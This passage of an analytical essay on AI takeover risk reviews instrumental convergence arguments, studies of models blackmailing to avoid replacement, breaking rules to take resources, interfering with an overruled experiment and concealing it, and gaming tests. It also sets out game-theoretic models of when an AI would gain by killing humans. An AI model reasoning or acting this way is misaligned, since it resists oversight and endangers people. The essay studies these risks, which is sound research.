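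An AI's tendency to keep its desires matters most for resistance to correction, and philosophers dispute this tendency. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* by Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Once the freight AI stops caring about delivery records, neglecting them no longer conflicts with any goal it has. But before the change, the AI could foresee that its successor would neglect the records, and that might be enough to make it resist.

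Thorstad's best objection is to the word "most". The theorem counts shuffled versions of an agent's goals, but an agent acts on the goals it has. If developers train an AI that wants to shut down when asked, it doesn't matter how many shuffled versions of it would refuse. The count is informative about a real AI only if training picks goals more or less at random, but developers look for systems that are useful and follow instructions.

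He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the AI can wander through but never leave. Dreamland has more states than either room, so the same counting argument implies that most goals favour going there, and that developers could make AI systems safe by telling them about it. An intelligent AI would presumably see that all the sheep-counting states amount to much the same thing, but in that case the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do.

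I think Thorstad is right about the counting, but Dreamland also shows that the worry depends on whether an AI has a lasting goal about the outside world. The freight AI would stay out of Dreamland because there are no delivery records there, and it would avoid shutdown for the same reason. Any AI with such a goal is in the same position, and no theorem is needed to show this. It is harder to predict whether training will produce such goals, and whether the AI will also care enough about people to hold back.

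Later theorems address a different weakness, that real AI systems don't behave optimally. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two further results. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) covered a broad class of decision-makers that someone could redirect from one goal to another, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argued that an agent that has learned a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Turner and Tadepalli's result still relies on counting possible goals, so Thorstad's objection applies to it too. Turner himself, according to *The Veto Variable*, has argued that trained systems don't optimise reward.

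Carlsmith's argument does not need the full claim that Thorstad attacks, which is that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek power on a large scale. Carlsmith's fourth premise is only that some of the systems in use will. Even one such system in a thousand would be dangerous unless the other systems or their users could stop it.

### Trade instead of seizure

One objection from economics is that even if AI systems wanted more resources, they would get more by trading with people than by fighting them. Wars destroy wealth, and the side that starts one may lose. Under the principle of comparative advantage, trade leaves both sides better off even when one is better at everything, because the more capable side can concentrate on the work where its advantage is greatest and the other on the work where its disadvantage is smallest.

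It shows that trading is better than having nothing to do with each other. It doesn't show that trading is better than taking. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the world produces 100 units of wealth a year and an AI can get 10 of them by trade. A successful seizure would destroy 20 units and give the AI the other 80, while a failed one would leave it with nothing. If p is its chance of success, seizure pays when:

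p × 80 > 10

So the AI does better by attacking if its chance of winning is above 12.5%. If it could get 40 units by trade, that chance would have to be above 50%, and if it could get 80, it would never do better by attacking.

Trade therefore protects people well as long as an AI would probably lose a fight. It also protects them if the AI already gets most of the available resources, but by then people have lost most of their economic power without a fight. Comparative advantage guarantees only that someone will gain by hiring people at some wage. If machines do everything more cheaply, that wage might not pay for the land and energy needed to keep a person alive, and an AI could gain more by using the land itself.

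An AI would also need some assurance that it could keep what it earned. The freight AI can't rely on a bargain with managers who might replace it next year. Peaceful trade also doesn't show that an AI has given up on seizing power, since selling things is one of the ways Carlsmith says an AI could gain power. Some theorists hope that intelligent agents will learn to cooperate for strategic reasons, but Carlsmith thinks it unwise to count on this when the AIs are much stronger than people, because the incentive to cooperate depends on how much power each side has.

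The objection is still useful because it suggests that people could make an attack less attractive by making it harder to seize power and by offering AI systems agreements they have good reason to believe people will keep. Both measures would work better on an AI with modest goals or a dislike of risk than on one with unlimited goals.

### Blackmail and sabotage in simulated companies

Thorstad doubts that language models will have the wildly wrong goals that a takeover requires. The usual examples of learned goals going wrong come from very simple systems, such as one that learned to open chests with keys and then started hoarding keys. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was superintelligent and its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. But a model that gives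 the right answer in conversation might act differently when carrying out a task.

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested this in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, a model acting as a company's agent learned that it was about to be taken offline and replaced, and that an employee involved in replacing it was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. A deliberately extreme version gave models the chance to let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

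The setting was highly artificial. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that models in such tests may be acting out a fictional role, and that their behaviour depends on whether they think someone is testing them. It makes a related criticism of studies in which models sabotaged their own shutdown during simple maths tasks. Follow-up work attributed much of that behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

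Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. The researchers think the model behaved as it did in the blackmail scenario partly because it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like the AIs in the fiction it had read. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. The explanation is not entirely reassuring, because a model acting out a story can still do real harm if it has tools such as email.

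Anthropic has since stopped its models from behaving this way in the test. According to *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter version of the same work, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that a good score can mislead, because training a model on situations very like the test improved its score without improving its behaviour in general. Training it to give users thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas improved the score just as much with about 1/28 of the data, and also improved its behaviour elsewhere.

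A later replication had the same difficulty. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on several companies' models, and none took the harmful action in 48 attempts. Developers have had time to prepare their models for such well-known scenarios, and the paper concludes that a real test would need harder, less public ones. With only 48 attempts, a true rate of several per cent could also have produced no cases.

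*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to look for new failures. In one, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment on another model's ability to report on itself, and the people in charge had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11 of them. The other eleven models concealed interference in only one of their 220 runs, although several often blocked or changed the experiment without permission and said so. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs.

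These models were resisting a human decision, which is one step towards a takeover, but they weren't trying to gain anything for themselves. Lynch and colleagues also caution against using the rates to rank models, because they searched for failures and adjusted the scenario against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test.

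### Power-seeking in routine work

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested what models do when nobody threatens them and little is at stake. They gave ten models seven routine computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking credits from another team. The shortcut was usually against the rules. They varied the conditions in eight ways and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

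Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The biggest factor was whether the official procedure worked. Models broke the rules in 4 of 210 baseline runs when it worked and in 37 of 210 when the experimenters blocked it. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference.

Permission and usefulness also affected how often models took the shortcut. When the rules allowed it, models took it 7.6 percentage points more often if it helped with the task than if it didn't. This supports the idea of instrumental convergence, that agents seek extra resources and access because these help them achieve other goals. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any model was planning against its users. In most cases, the model had tried the official procedure first and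 took the shortcut to finish the task.

The traces are also relevant to Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o. A closer review confirmed 83 of the 86 cases, and in 69 of those 83 the model had opened the relevant rules, or a document that set out the limits, before it broke them. Some models reasoned that the finance department could sort things out afterwards. So a model that can read and explain a rule may still break it, though moving a few credits is much less serious than infecting everyone with tumours.

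In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for power-seeking in a more open-ended setting. They put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system for 2,800 tasks. No task required extra power, but the model had opportunities to take some, for example by giving itself lasting access to the machine. In some runs they warned the model that they would terminate it if it failed too many tests.

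After correcting for errors by the AI judges that scored the runs, Azarm and colleagues estimated power-seeking rates of 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. The judges caught every case in which experimenters explicitly told models to seek power, so the test can detect at least obvious power-seeking. Models gamed the tests and resisted changes to their goals more markedly than they sought power. For a takeover, the resistance is more worrying than the gaming, because people would have to change an AI's goals to correct its behavior.

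Both experiments used short tasks in closed environments, with no real users and no other agents to work with. OpenAI's agents went much further when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A patient AI with large ambitions would also have had little reason to reveal itself in these tests, because extra access to a practice machine would barely help it and getting caught could ruin its plans. The low rates are good evidence that the models tested rarely grab power on impulse, but much weaker evidence about an AI that could wait for a better opportunity.

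## Killing people as a precaution

Even if an AI waited for a good opportunity to seize power, people might still stop it by switching it off, retraining it or building something to replace it. The AI could conclude that it would be safer if they were dead, even if it had no ill will towards anyone. The possibility that people would interfere might be enough, without any evidence that they were planning to.

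### Three moments

An AI might have this reason to kill while it is taking power, while it is trying to hold on to power, or when people could threaten it only by building another AI.

Killing to win power is part of the takeover itself. Ryan Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, says the takeover could kill most people or almost nobody, depending on how much mass killing would improve the AI's chances. Paul Christiano adds that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. Failed attempts could also be deadly. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely that at least one would benefit from something like a pandemic. Greenblatt therefore thinks some measures could save many lives even if they didn't prevent a takeover.

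An AI might also kill people after taking power, to keep it. For example, it might control the armed forces and most of the power grid while thousands of engineers still know how to cut its cables. Greenblatt thinks killing most people could improve such an AI's odds of staying in control, by a little or a lot.

An AI that had nothing to fear from people themselves could still have reason to kill them to stop them from building a rival. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than running surveillance that caught every attempt to build a rival while clever people tried to evade it.

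This argument explains why an AI would want to stop people from building advanced AI, but the AI could do that without killing them. People would probably need specialised chips and large data centres to build a rival. The AI could destroy both, leaving everyone with 1990s-level computers. One commenter on Soares's post doubts that surveillance would take many resources, because an advanced AI could assign several superintelligent police to each person, and running them would take little energy compared with keeping that person alive.

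*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues released in 2025, includes a killing of this general kind. The US and China race to build better AI, and in one of the two endings neither slows down. The AI systems gain control of the economy, largely with people's cooperation, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons. By then people are more an obstacle to the AI's expansion than a danger to it, so the killing is partly a way to make room for factories.

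### Guarding people or killing them

One can write the AI's choice as a comparison of expected losses. Let V be everything the AI hopes to achieve, in whatever units it cares about. If it leaves people alive and guards them, it pays a cost g and runs a risk m that they will make it lose V anyway. If it kills them, it pays a cost k and runs a risk r of losing V because the attack fails or something else goes wrong. The AI does better by killing people when:

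mV + g > rV + k

The cost k includes whatever the AI loses by not having people around, such as their work. The table uses made-up numbers for two AIs.

| | Weak AI | Very strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value at stake (V) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Risk from guarding people (m) | 20% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Cost of guarding them (g) | 50,000 | 1 |
| Risk from killing them (r) | 10% | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Cost of killing them (k) | 30,000 | 0.5 |
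| Expected loss from guarding (mV + g) | 250,000 | 2 |
| Expected loss from killing (rV + k) | 130,000 | 1 |
| Advantage of killing | 120,000 | 1 |

Both AIs do better by killing people, but the strong one gains only a millionth of everything it hopes to achieve. It would spare everyone if it valued their survival even slightly more than that. The weak AI would spare them only if it valued their survival at more than 12% of everything it hopes to achieve.

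This is why Christiano and Greenblatt expect weaker AIs to have more reason to kill. Greenblatt thinks a less powerful AI would find it harder to be very confident of winning while leaving people alive. Christiano calls the benefit of killing people a rounding error for a very powerful AI. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well under one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

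Even the "weak" AI is strong enough to have a good chance of winning. If its risk from killing rose from 10% to 25%, its expected loss from killing would be 280,000, and it would do better to leave people alone.

Guarding people would expose the AI to risk for as long as they lived, while most of the risk of killing them would come during the attempt. A 1% yearly chance that people break free adds up to about 63% over a century, so an AI with long-term goals might kill people over a risk that is small in any one year. But if it expected to become much stronger soon, it would also expect the yearly risk to shrink, and it might need to guard people closely for only a short time.

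### Why both sides might attack

The discussion so far has treated the threat people pose to the AI as fixed. But people would respond to what they expected the AI to do, and the AI would know this. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models the situation as a game between humans and AIs in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack in the paper's model is anything intended to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, which for humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it.

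Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that current law pushes both humans and AIs towards attacking. An AI is the property of the company that made it. If, for example, its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The company benefits from the replacement, but everyone who might take the company's side shares the danger of retaliation. An AI that killed only the chief executive would face reprisals from a much larger group, so it has a reason either to do nothing or to attack on a scale that leaves nobody able to respond.

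In the payoff table, the first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

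The order of the payoffs matters here, not their exact size. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker can use resources the other side would have used, that fighting destroys resources, that attacking first is better than having to defend, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. They acknowledge that other games might fit better, but chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

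Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects humans to destroy it if they can. A law against deleting AIs might help, but only with the right payoffs. Under such a law, humans would still make the AI work for them but would have to treat it better. The AI would rebel unless it got more than 1,000, and humans would gain nothing by using it unless they kept more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to repeal the law later, since whatever the AI gained from it would come out of their share.

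### Contracts with AIs

Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property. Corporations already have these rights. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time.

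In one example, each side gains 3 units from every deal. After 1,667 deals, each has earned 5,001 units, slightly more than it would get from a successful surprise attack. These gains keep growing as long as trade continues, so both sides have a reason to keep the peace.

The calculation ignores discounting, meaning that the AI might value later deals less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more deals are needed. That is true only if the AI is patient enough. If each deal is worth a fraction d less to it than the one before, all future deals together are worth:

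3 + 3(1 − d) + 3(1 − d)² + … = 3/d

This is less than 5,000 whenever d is more than 0.06%, no matter how many deals there are. A small chance after each deal that trade will end for good has the same effect. The remedy therefore works only if both sides expect trade to last a long time.

Fear could still start a war even if trade was worth more than an attack. Suppose peaceful trade would eventually earn each side 6,000. An AI that trades gets nothing if humans attack. An AI that attacks gets 5,000 if humans keep the peace and 1,000 if they attack too. Trading is the better choice only if the AI thinks there is more than a 50% chance that humans will keep the peace. If trade were worth 10,000, a chance of about 17% would be enough. Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem and think that granting AIs rights would itself help to show that humans intend to cooperate.

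They also cite evidence that trade makes people less violent towards each other. In one review, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these groups could easily do without the other, while a powerful AI might be able to do without humans.

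Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail against an AI that could win a war with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade. Their claim is about moderately powerful AIs, roughly human-level with a wide margin on either side. Even one of these might gain more by taking people's share of energy than by trading with them if it was short of energy, though one short only of chips could still gain by hiring people to maintain its servers.

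The most serious objection is that rights could make AIs more dangerous. An AI with property could buy computing power, weapons and political influence, then attack once it no longer needed to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model, war is almost certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it. They admit that humans might have some chance of winning an earlier war but none of winning a later one. To prevent this, they suggest banning AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. They would also refuse AIs a general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

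Their reply depends on the assumption that war would otherwise be almost certain. They think that AIs too weak to threaten humanity, including today's systems, would gain little from rights. But people may be unable to tell when an AI has become strong enough to do so. If developers could still have shut a misaligned AI down safely, giving it money and legal protection would have created a new danger.

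### Could an AI kill everyone?

An AI's reason to kill people matters only if it could kill them. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, led a study of whether AI could cause human extinction, which he described in a 2025 opinion piece in Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI a conclusive extinction threat, because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They then looked for ways the hypothesis might be wrong.

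They considered three routes:

- Nuclear war: they concluded that it would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world.
- Disease: they judged engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- Climate change: they thought people could survive an acceleration of ordinary warming, but that an AI could make the Earth uninhabitable with much more powerful greenhouse gases.

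Vermeer's team says that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible. They concluded that an AI could succeed only if it made extinction its objective, gained control of the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and then kept operating without people.

The study examined whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. An AI killing people as a precaution would also not need to kill everyone. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and that a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. But survivors scattered across the world would have little chance of shutting down a powerful AI, and would be unlikely to build a rival for generations. The difficulty of killing the last few thousand people is therefore reassuring about extinction,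 but it is little evidence of whether an AI could kill enough people to feel secure.

Vermeer advises against halting AI development as a precaution, because people care about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that many leading AI researchers have warned of extinction. Vermeer's finding that extinction is difficult but possible doesn't settle how much risk is worth taking. Vermeer does recommend AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. The last three would make mass killing harder or more likely to fail.

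### Reasons to keep people alive

An AI that killed everyone would have to run its own power stations, mines and chip factories. Until robots could do all this work, mass killing would destroy the industry that kept the AI running. This dependence on human labour is strong protection, but it would weaken as the economy automated.

An AI might also need human allies. Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer people could help it keep their support for a transitional period. Officials willing to help an AI gain influence might turn against it once it began killing their fellow citizens. An AI that no longer needed their help would lose this reason to limit the killing.

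However, surveillance becomes easier as the AI gets stronger. Once guarding people takes almost no effort, the AI gains almost nothing by killing them, and very weak reasons could decide whether it does. Christiano suggests, for example, that an AI might spare people because it suspects that its victory is a simulation set up by someone who rewards AIs for behaving kindly. Soares finds such arguments relatively implausible.

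People could try to give AIs further reasons not to attack. Salib and Goldstein mention an off switch, which would make war riskier for an AI even if it worked only some of the time. But the switch would also make it riskier for the AI to leave people alive, which could give it more reason to kill them before they used the switch. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, such as an attack on humanity. This avoids the problem because it would set an AI back badly, but only if the AI attacked. People would have to trust that the system wouldn't go off by accident.

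The greatest danger may come from an AI that no longer needs people but can't yet guard them easily. How long an AI would stay in that position depends partly on how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. Soares suspects that he and Christiano disagree about this, and he doubts that there would be drawn-out fights over resources. If one AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly, it would spend little time in the position where people threatened it most. But if several AIs stayed evenly matched for years, each might fear that people would side with a competitor, and killing people could remain worthwhile for much longer.

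## Destruction as a side effect

An AI that faced no threat from people and had no goal of hurting them could still kill them by using up the resources they need to survive. Nate Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

In the simplest case, AI systems run mines, power stations and factories, and put most of the output into building more of them. Each new site takes land and water, and nearly all the energy it uses ends up as heat. A solar farm might replace one wheat field, and a smelter might use the water that irrigated another. If people starve as a result, the harm is a side effect of the expansion.

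If the industry ran on sunlight, land might run short first. Solar farms that produced 20 watts per square metre, a round figure averaged over day and night, would need about a million square kilometres, roughly the area of Egypt, to supply all the energy people use today. After between five and six doublings, they would cover as much land as all the world's farmland, and after just over seven, as much as all the land on Earth. The AIs might start with deserts, but only if those were the cheapest places to build. A nuclear-powered industry would need much less land, and heat would be the more important limit.

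### The waste-heat calculation

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the world's energy consumption in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. That is 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat hardly affects the climate today.

Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre. The Earth's surface is four times the area of the disc that faces the Sun, and the Earth reflects about 30% of the light, so on average it absorbs:

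1,360 ÷ 4 × 0.7 = 238 watts per square metre

Earth absorbs 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, about 5,900 times human energy use. If energy use kept doubling, its waste heat would equal absorbed sunlight between the twelfth and thirteenth doubling, since twelve doublings multiply energy use by 4,096 and thirteen by 8,192.

Much less than that would be dangerous. A planet sheds heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. The Earth's average is about 288 degrees on that scale (15 °C), which gives:

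Warming = 288 × ((1 + waste heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^¼ − 1)

Balbi and Lingam take three danger points from earlier research. The table gives the waste heat needed to reach each one.

| Warming | Likely effect | Waste heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from 2022 | Years at 2% growth | Years if energy use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Global collapse of biodiversity | 9% | 9 | 315 | 9 |
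| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 18% | 10 | 350 | 10 |
| 42 °C | The planet starts to lose its water | 72% | 12 | 420 | 12 |
| 54 °C | Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight | 100% | 12.5 | 440 | 12.5 |

The danger begins when waste heat reaches about a tenth of absorbed sunlight. The 6 °C figure is the least certain of the three because it comes from simulations of how extinctions spread through ecosystems, while the 42 °C figure depends mostly on physics.

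Errors in the inputs would make little difference to when the danger comes. The formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere that would add to the warming, so Balbi and Lingam regard its results as underestimates. When they compared it with detailed climate simulations for the continental US and western Europe, it gave 0.36 °C, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. Even if the true warming were twice as large, the danger would come only about one doubling sooner. If machines somehow gave off a tenth of the heat, it would come a little over three doublings later.

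Solar power heats the planet less, because panels add heat only by absorbing light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. Perfectly black panels covering a fifth of the Earth's surface would absorb enough of this light to cause the first 6 °C of warming. That area equals about two thirds of the Earth's land, so a solar-powered industry that stayed on land would probably cover enough farmland to starve people before it made the planet too hot for them.

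### How fast industry could grow

The growth rate determines whether this is a problem for the next decade or for the next few centuries. Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the start of the industrial era, doubling every 35 years. At that rate, people would have three centuries to react. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, similarly places the thermodynamic limit to growth less than 400 years away.

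Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could grow much faster, doubling its output roughly every year. He bases this on US industry data. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others. Once machines do all the work, growth depends on how quickly factories, mines and power stations can produce their own replacements, including everything their suppliers need. The slowest sector limits growth, and the series finds that with current technology this sector is energy production.

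Most economists expect far less from AI, at most a few percentage points of extra growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* questions whether growth can run far above 3% a year, and says the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times today's output. If output could never grow past that level, about five doublings from today, and energy use rose in step with it, waste heat would never become dangerous. By contrast, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically. The disagreement is partly about whether full automation will happen, which input-output tables can't show.

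Even if Binder is right about the growth rate, the nine-year figure holds only if energy use rises as quickly as output. If it rose half as quickly, nine years would become eighteen. The AIs also have to want to keep growing, and industry has to stay on Earth through all nine doublings, although an AI that could build in space might move its hottest work there.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives a commercial reason to expect this last condition to hold. If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Training AIs on harder problems also tends to make them more persistent. His example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model. In a hacking exercise where the target software had failed to start, o1 found a way to start it and read out the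 answer. This is good evidence that training produces persistence, but an AI can be very persistent about a task and still stop when it is done.

### The cost of sparing people

*But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an indifferent AI would take the Earth's resources if it gained more from them than it used to get them. People who think an AI would leave the Earth alone often point out that the rest of the universe is vastly larger, but on this argument the AI could take both. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls on it in a day. Burning the biosphere would therefore bring a one-time gain worth about ten days of sunlight, and the AI could then put solar panels on the bare ground. An AI might also surround the Sun with collectors, which would freeze the Earth even if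 nobody touched it.

Yudkowsky calculates how much sunlight the AI would lose by leaving a gap in those collectors for the Earth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so the AI would lose that fraction of the sunlight if the gap followed the Earth around its orbit. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to pay. A fixed gap around the whole orbit would lose the AI much more, about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sunlight.

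In his reply to Soares, Paul Christiano thinks pollution from rapid industrialisation is a more plausible cause of death than collectors around the Sun. The outcome then depends on how much keeping the Earth liveable would slow the AI down. Christiano guesses the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt thinks it would probably be under a month and very likely under a year.

A patient AI loses very little by delaying briefly. It loses only the distant galaxies that the universe's expansion carries permanently out of reach while it waits. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the number of galaxies within reach fell evenly to zero over ten billion years. The AI would then lose one part in ten billion by waiting a year, and about one part in 120 billion by waiting a month. Both are well below Greenblatt's ceiling of a billionth.

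Soares doesn't really dispute these resource estimates. His post is about an AI that cares nothing for people, and such an AI wouldn't give up even a trillionth of its resources for them. Christiano objects that this skips the important question of whether an AI would care a tiny amount. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on protecting the environment, respecting gods they don't believe in and treating fictional characters well.

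### Whether slight concern is likely

Soares thinks that making an AI care slightly about people, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why. An AI might pick up a weak preference for "free people getting what they want" among millions of others, but the others would affect how it acted on this one. An AI that wanted to conserve people might still alter them, just as people who want to conserve nature might still edit out the parasites that eat animals alive.

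The preference could also mean many things. An AI might grant every wish, including the first one anybody makes for everyone to die, or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these only as illustrations. They expect an AI simply to consume the Earth, according to *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the supplement.

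In the comments on his own post, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he doesn't count being replaced by an improved copy as survival. So he and Christiano disagree less about whether AIs will have slight preferences about people than about whether those preferences will protect the people now alive.

Most of the supplement's examples show slight concern failing to produce a good future, which is a much higher standard than survival. People might survive if an AI merely avoided trampling on whoever was already there. One commenter on Soares's post expects AIs trained on human culture to acquire such a norm, which would protect octopus people as readily as humans. The norm would avoid much of the difficulty of interpreting human wishes, though an AI would still need to count humans among those the norm protects.

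Other commenters asked whether today's language models are evidence that AIs can learn to care, since many of them seem to. Soares answered that a model can predict how a caring person would sound without caring itself. Even if it did care, he expects it would care about things that merely correlate with human welfare today. No test of current models can settle this, because his prediction is about what they would do with far more power.

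### When slight concern fails

Even an AI with the right kind of concern for people would not spare them if doing so meant giving up too much. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that would lose much more than a millionth of everything it hopes to gain if it were delayed by a month. An AI would need only slight impatience to lose a millionth, since valuing results about 0.001% less for each year of waiting would be enough. At 10% less per year, it would lose nearly 1% by waiting a month. However, Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI gains less from rewards that take years to win and has more reason to accept a deal with people now.

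Competition between AIs also increases what an AI gives up by protecting people. Suppose two AIs start with equal industry and each doubles it every year. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with about 6% less industry than the other, and its share of the total falls from 50% to 48.6%. That loss is about 14 million times as large as a billionth of the total. If the two were at war, the 6% might decide who won. Christiano thinks fighting of this kind, with AIs hurrying to grow or seizing resources from people, is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

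If both AIs paused together, neither would lose its share, and each would again give up almost nothing. They would need some way to check each other's factories, and at least one of them would have to care enough to propose the pause. They might just as easily agree to divide everything between themselves and leave people out. It also wouldn't help much if most AIs were content to grow slowly, because a single AI that grew fast could ruin the climate for everybody unless the others stopped it.

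An AI might also care slightly about people but never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their other work, even when these need few resources, because someone still has to pay attention to them. Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault suggests a similar problem. If Arnault spent his whole fortune on $77 purchases, he could make about two billion of them, but there are far more than two billion things he might buy. Still, Greenblatt thinks it unlikely that an AI would forget about people. An AI already planning industry across a whole planet could add one more constraint more easily than a busy company can.

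### Shelters and a liveable Earth

An AI could keep people alive without keeping the Earth fit to live on. Greenblatt says that an AI that cared very slightly about people might still boil the oceans and keep them alive in a shelter. He thinks preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, but keeping people in shelters would take even less. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take less still, around a trillionth. He counts being run as software as survival only if the people agree to it or would accept it on reflection.

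Keeping humanity alive would take only a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a figure Yudkowsky mentions as enough to keep everyone's bodies going. That is about a 200,000th of the sunlight. Growing their food under lamps would take perhaps a hundred times more, or about a 2,000th.

An AI that barely cared about humans might not save all eight billion of them, though. If it wanted only the species to continue, a few thousand people in one shelter would be enough. It would also have to build the shelters before the harvests failed, and at one doubling a year there would be little time. The resources needed to preserve the species are therefore weaker evidence than they seem about whether the people now alive would survive. That would depend on whether the AI cared about each person or only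 about there being some people.

### While people can still say stop

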